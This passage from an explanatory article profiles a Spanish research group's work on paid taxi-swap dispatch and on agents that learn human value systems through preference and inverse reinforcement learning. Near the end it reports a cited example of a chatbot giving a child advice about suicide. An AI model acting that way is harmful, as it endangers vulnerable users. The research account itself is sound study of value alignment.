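The benefit depended on how busy the taxis were. The figures below are for trips between the centre and the outskirts, when drivers don't know customers' destinations in advance.

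| Customers per hour | Average wait without swaps | Average wait with paid swaps | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 minutes | 1.15 minutes | 4% |
| 2,500 | 3.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 48% |
| 4,000 | 49.0 minutes | 46.2 minutes | 6% |

Swaps helped most when the fleet was close to its limit. With fewer customers, a free taxi was usually nearby, and with many more, there were not enough taxis. At 2,500 customers an hour, a fleet whose drivers had to accept every change cut waiting by 51%, so needing the drivers' consent made little difference to waiting times.

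Drivers were harder to persuade with compensation when they knew where customers were going, because they could then lose a lucrative trip as well as a short pick-up. The best method still reduced waiting by 45% at the same level of demand. The improvement from a version that minimized only distance fell from 36% to 5%, because the service could rarely afford the compensation.

The scheme doesn't compensate passengers for longer waits. In the two-taxi example, the first customer's taxi comes from two kilometres away instead of one, which adds about three and a half minutes at the simulation's constant speed of 17 kilometres an hour. The researchers said they had not aimed for realism, and the simulated taxis drove in straight lines with no traffic. The results are therefore better evidence for comparing dispatch methods than for predicting waiting times in Madrid.

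The taxi system later went through the same kind of legal review as the junction auction. This time the team also changed the prototype to follow the lawyers' recommendations, then used simulations to choose between several versions that would be legal. Billhardt, Santos and colleagues (2022) describe this work in *Streamlining Advanced Taxi Assignment Strategies based on Legal Analysis*.

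## Agents that learn human values, 2023–2026

Lawyers could tell Ossowski and his colleagues whether a junction auction or a taxi scheme was lawful, but a lawful agreement can still conflict with what people care about. For example, the agent of the pharmacy that needs a courier may find a licensed firm that delivers on time for €13 by sending an old diesel van past a primary school. The deal breaks no rule and both agents have done their jobs, but a pharmacist who cares about clean air might have turned it down.

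In *Autonomía basada en valores* (2026), Billhardt, Fernández and colleagues argue that agents must coordinate and comply with the law, but that society won't accept them on that basis alone. As people delegate more abstract tasks, agents make more decisions by themselves, some of which will be moral. Similar questions arise in public administration, where Spanish regions set their own rules for allocating school places within a national law. Researchers could use the published results to study which values each region's rules promote.

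The group aims to build value-aware agents, which hold an explicit representation of human values and can reason with and about them. The term comes from Nardine Osman's work. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) presents value awareness as going beyond value alignment, which is the degree to which an option, action or system promotes a human value such as comfort or fairness. An agent could act in line with people's values just by imitating people, but a value-aware agent should also be able to explain its choice in terms of those values.

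### Labels, groundings and weights

Andrés Holgado-Sánchez, a doctoral researcher at CETINIA, is the first author of the group's main papers on learning values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the fullest account of the model. Its authors include Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt, Fernández and Ossowski.

In this model, a value starts as a label, such as "efficiency". A value grounding then defines each value in computable terms for one domain, as a score or ranking of options. For car trips, the efficiency score could be the negative of the travel time, and the sustainability score the negative of the fuel used. Each agent also has a value system, which ranks options by their alignment with several values, using a weighted sum of the scores.

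Suppose a driver can take a short route through a congested city centre or a slightly slower motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For this driver, efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability:

City route: 2 × (−1.8) + 1 × (−2.0) = −5.6

Motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + 1 × (−1.2) = −5.4

The driver chooses the motorway, although it is worse on efficiency, which counts double, because its advantage in fuel is much larger than its disadvantage in time. The driver would choose the city route only if efficiency counted more than about 2.7 times as much as sustainability. Under some other models, which rank values strictly, the driver would choose the city route regardless of the difference in fuel.

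The weights have meaning only relative to the units. If the efficiency scores are in hours, converting them to half-hours doubles them, and the same weights then favour the city route by −9.2 to −9.6. "Efficiency counts double" therefore describes the driver only with a particular grounding.

The model also assumes that people roughly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. This assumption is reasonable for travel time but less so for fairness, which one person may understand as balanced give and take and another as an equal division of work. Because the model adds scores together, an option that does badly on one value can make up for it on another, which leaves little room for absolute duties. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues hypothesize that a weighted sum can reproduce the results of human reasoning accurately enough for an artificial agent to use,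 but they don't claim that people reason this way.

### Learning the meanings, then the weights

Engineers could write the scores and weights by hand, but they might get them wrong, and people often don't know which values drive their own choices. The four researchers therefore split the problem into two learning steps.

The first step learns the grounding from compared pairs. For each value, experts compare two trips and indicate how much better one is than the other. If the trips' true scores are a and b, the strength of the preference for the first trip is:

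y = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The result is 0.5 when the trips are equally good and approaches 1 as the first trip becomes better. Comparing the city route with the motorway gives 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability. A neural network adjusts its scores until they reproduce these numbers. The researchers proved that if the comparisons are exact and link all the trips, and the network fits them perfectly, the learned scores for those trips differ from the true ones only by a constant. This difference doesn't affect any ranking. Real people can't supply such exact numbers, but they could rate each trip on a scale, and a program could convert the ratings.

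Watching what people choose would not be enough for this step. If somebody always picks option A over B and C, an observer learns that A is best but not whether B is better than C.

The second step does use observed behaviour, from which inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent seems to pursue. The first step has already fixed the scores, so only the weights are missing. The program starts with trial weights, calculates how an agent with those weights would act, and compares how often that agent and the real one take each action in each situation. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

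### Simulated firefighters and drivers

The researchers first tried the method on a simulated fire in a tall building. The two values were professionalism and "proximity", which means saving as many lives as possible, no matter what. Evacuating people scores well on proximity, but it can score badly on professionalism if the fire is fierce and the firefighter knows little about the building. The simulation has 1,200 possible situations, and the network learned the scores from comparisons of 10,000 pairs of action sequences.

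The team then created six firefighters with different weights, from one who cared only about proximity to one who cared only about professionalism. The program recovered every weight to within about 0.002. Given randomly chosen pairs of action sequences, it correctly predicted each firefighter's preference more than 99% of the time.

The second test used part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments and three values. One simulated driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The program learned weights of 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, but an agent using them chose the same routes as the driver, apart from ties.

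This happened because the values were correlated. In the simulation, cars use less fuel on faster roads, so a road that is good for efficiency is usually good for sustainability too. If two values always had identical scores, only the sum of their weights would affect the choice, so weights of 0 and 0.6 would lead to the same routes as 0.3 and 0.3. The correlation in Shanghai was weaker than that, but strong enough for different weights to explain the same trips. Watching the driver for longer on the same roads wouldn't show which weights were the driver's.

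The error hardly matters for predicting routes, but the learned weights wrongly suggest that the driver cares about sustainability, and explaining choices is one of the main reasons to represent values explicitly. The error could also affect behaviour if conditions changed, for instance if new engines used less fuel on slow roads. Even on the existing roads, the learned weights ranked the two trips differently from the driver in about 5% of randomly chosen pairs, which included poor routes that the driver would never take.

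Both tests were easier than learning from real people would be. As the model assumes, the simulated agents added up their values with fixed weights and considered other factors only to break ties. The training also used the agents' policies, the complete rules by which they chose actions, whereas a researcher studying real drivers would have only a sample of trips. The results are good evidence that the method can recover a value system of the assumed form, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far the results apply to real data.

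### Swiss rail travellers

The group had already worked with real choices in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), by Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues. The choices came from an earlier Swiss survey in which 388 people each chose nine times between two train routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains).

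This study looked for the value systems of a whole society. Averaging everyone's weights could hide real divisions, since a society split evenly between left and right can have the same average as a society of centrists. The program therefore sorts people into groups that share one grounding but have different weights for time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. It alternates between assigning each traveller to the group whose weights fit best and improving the weights and the grounding.

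The researchers judged the results by three measures. Coherence is the share of comparisons on single values, such as "this route is more comfortable", that the shared grounding reproduces. Representativeness is the share of a person's actual choices that their group's value system reproduces, averaged over everyone. Conciseness is the share of choices on which the two most similar groups disagree, so a high figure means that the groups are distinct.

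A single value system matched 80.7% of choices, two matched 81.5% and three matched 84.5%. With three groups, about 262 travellers put comfort first, 88 put time first and 38 put cost first. The program wasn't given people's reasons for travelling, but 23% of the time group were on business trips, compared with 9% of all travellers. In the cost group, 16% were going shopping, twice the overall share. Both patterns make sense, although the shoppers in the cost group were only about six people.

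The paper's table puts conciseness, a measure of how distinct the three groups are, at 0.429 (42.9%), but its text gives 46.1% without explaining the difference. On either figure, the groups disagree often enough to be worth separating.

Coherence was perfect, but this shows only that the network reproduced the researchers' definitions of the values. The researchers assumed that a faster route was more time-efficient, a cheaper one was more cost-efficient, and one with both a shorter headway and fewer changes was more comfortable. Nobody asked the travellers what the values meant to them. In 28% of the choices, neither route was better on both parts of comfort, so the definition did not constrain how the network scored comfort. When there was only one group, the network put almost all the weight on comfort, and the researchers suspected that this lack of constraint was the reason. The "comfort"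 that most travellers seemed to value may therefore include other things.

### What explicit values cost in accuracy

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from human feedback to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It gives each answer one overall score, without separating the values behind it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues trained a reward model of this kind on the rail choices and compared it with several versions of their own method.

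| Method | Choices matched | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model | 96.4% | About 50% or less |
| One value system, meanings loosely enforced | 89.5% | 64% for time, 90% for cost, 95% for comfort |
| Three value systems, meanings strictly enforced | 84.5% | 100% |
| One value system, meanings strictly enforced | 80.7% | 100% |
| One value system, meanings learned before weights | 75.0% | 100% |

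The plain model predicted the travellers' choices best, but the parts of its network meant to represent time, cost and comfort did about as well as guessing. Preserving the meanings of these values lowered prediction accuracy by about 12 percentage points with three groups and 16 with one. The researchers concluded that simple values with fixed weights could not fully explain the choices.

The last row shows why it can be a mistake to learn the meanings first. Suppose route A is best for time and worst for comfort, route B is the reverse, and route C is in the middle on both. A traveller prefers A to B and B to C. If A scores 1 for time and 0 for comfort, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.3 and 0.3, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, matching the traveller's ranking. But the network could also give C scores of 0.3 and 0.7, since C would still be in the middle on both values.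 C's total would then be 0.46, higher than B's, and no other weights could produce the right order. The rail method avoids this by adjusting meanings and weights together. The 2026 method learns the meanings first, but it uses comparisons that state how much better one option is than another, which determines the sizes of the scores.

All the percentages in the table should be treated with caution, because the paper doesn't mention holding back any choices for testing. A flexible reward model can partly memorise the choices it learns from, so 96.4% may be too high. The gain from adding groups may also be inflated, because each traveller joined the group that best fitted their nine answers, and the researchers used those same answers for scoring.

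### Tests on unseen choices

A follow-up study, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, supports this concern. It appeared in the AAMAS proceedings on 24 May 2026, according to Consorcio Madroño. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, again including Ossowski and Billhardt, kept back half of the comparisons for testing. This time, all the agents were simulated. One test used a smaller version of the fire, and the other used a driverless car that had to balance reaching its destination with safety and comfort.

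| Method | Unseen preferences matched, firefighters | Unseen preferences matched, car |
|---|---|---|
| Method from the rail study | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| Existing method without groups | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| New method | 96.8% | 90.8% |

The five researchers concluded that the rail study's method had not generalised to unseen comparisons. Agents they trained on its scores also behaved badly in both simulations. These results don't show how well the method would predict new choices by the Swiss travellers, but they are a good reason not to treat 84.5% as a forecast.

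The new method collects comparisons throughout learning. The program repeatedly tries out the behaviour that its current scores favour, and agents compare the results, both on each value and overall. This can reveal when the scores reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Each agent needs to answer only according to its own value system, whereas the existing method may require answers for any combination of weights.

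In the car simulation, the program sorted 14 different value systems into only four to six groups, and it reproduced only about 75% of unseen comparisons about comfort. Results varied between runs, and the researchers said that the method would have to work with fewer questions before real people could use it.

All these methods also need someone to supply a list of relevant values. Ossowski has been working on this earlier step with Eduardo de la Cruz Fernández and Marcelo Karanik, using large language models. Their paper *Value Lens* (2025) starts from the need to identify whether an action promotes a value. *Identifying and Understanding Human Values in Text*, which they presented in March 2026, describes a language-model system for finding values in text.

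### Views on alignment and risk

The group states its views most clearly for general readers in *Autonomía basada en valores*, which Ossowski wrote with Billhardt, Fernández and Holgado-Sánchez. It is apparently a chapter of *Ingeniería de la inteligencia artificial responsable* (2026), a Spanish book on responsible AI edited by Alonso Betanzos, Peña, Carles Sierra and others. The chapter doesn't discuss whether advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe or whether developers should slow down, so it isn't evidence of Ossowski's position on either question.

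Billhardt and colleagues describe a risk of delegation. The more sophisticated the tasks people hand over to an agent, the less they can supervise its decisions and the more those decisions affect their lives. The four researchers compare the difficulty of specifying a goal to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and regretted it when he touched his food and family. Designers must also specify which means an agent may use, but they often don't. As an example of unethical behaviour, the researchers mention a chatbot giving a child advice about suicide, and cite news coverage of a lawsuit over ChatGPT.

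Billhardt and colleagues are more cautious about whose values an agent should follow. They discuss the Moral Machine experiment, in which people from many countries judged what a driverless car should do when every option would kill somebody. Respondents from Western countries tended to prefer that the car not intervene, those from Eastern countries gave weight to who was obeying the law, and those from Southern countries also considered social status and gender. Billhardt and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether a car should follow its society's values directly, but they expect people to be reluctant to accept one that ignores those values completely.

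The four researchers favour agents that reason about values while they run over systems with values built in from the start, because this is more flexible. The current methods assume that people share one meaning of a value, but the researchers also want to study societies whose members disagree about it. Most people agree that time efficiency means arriving sooner, but groups may have radically different ideas of justice or freedom.
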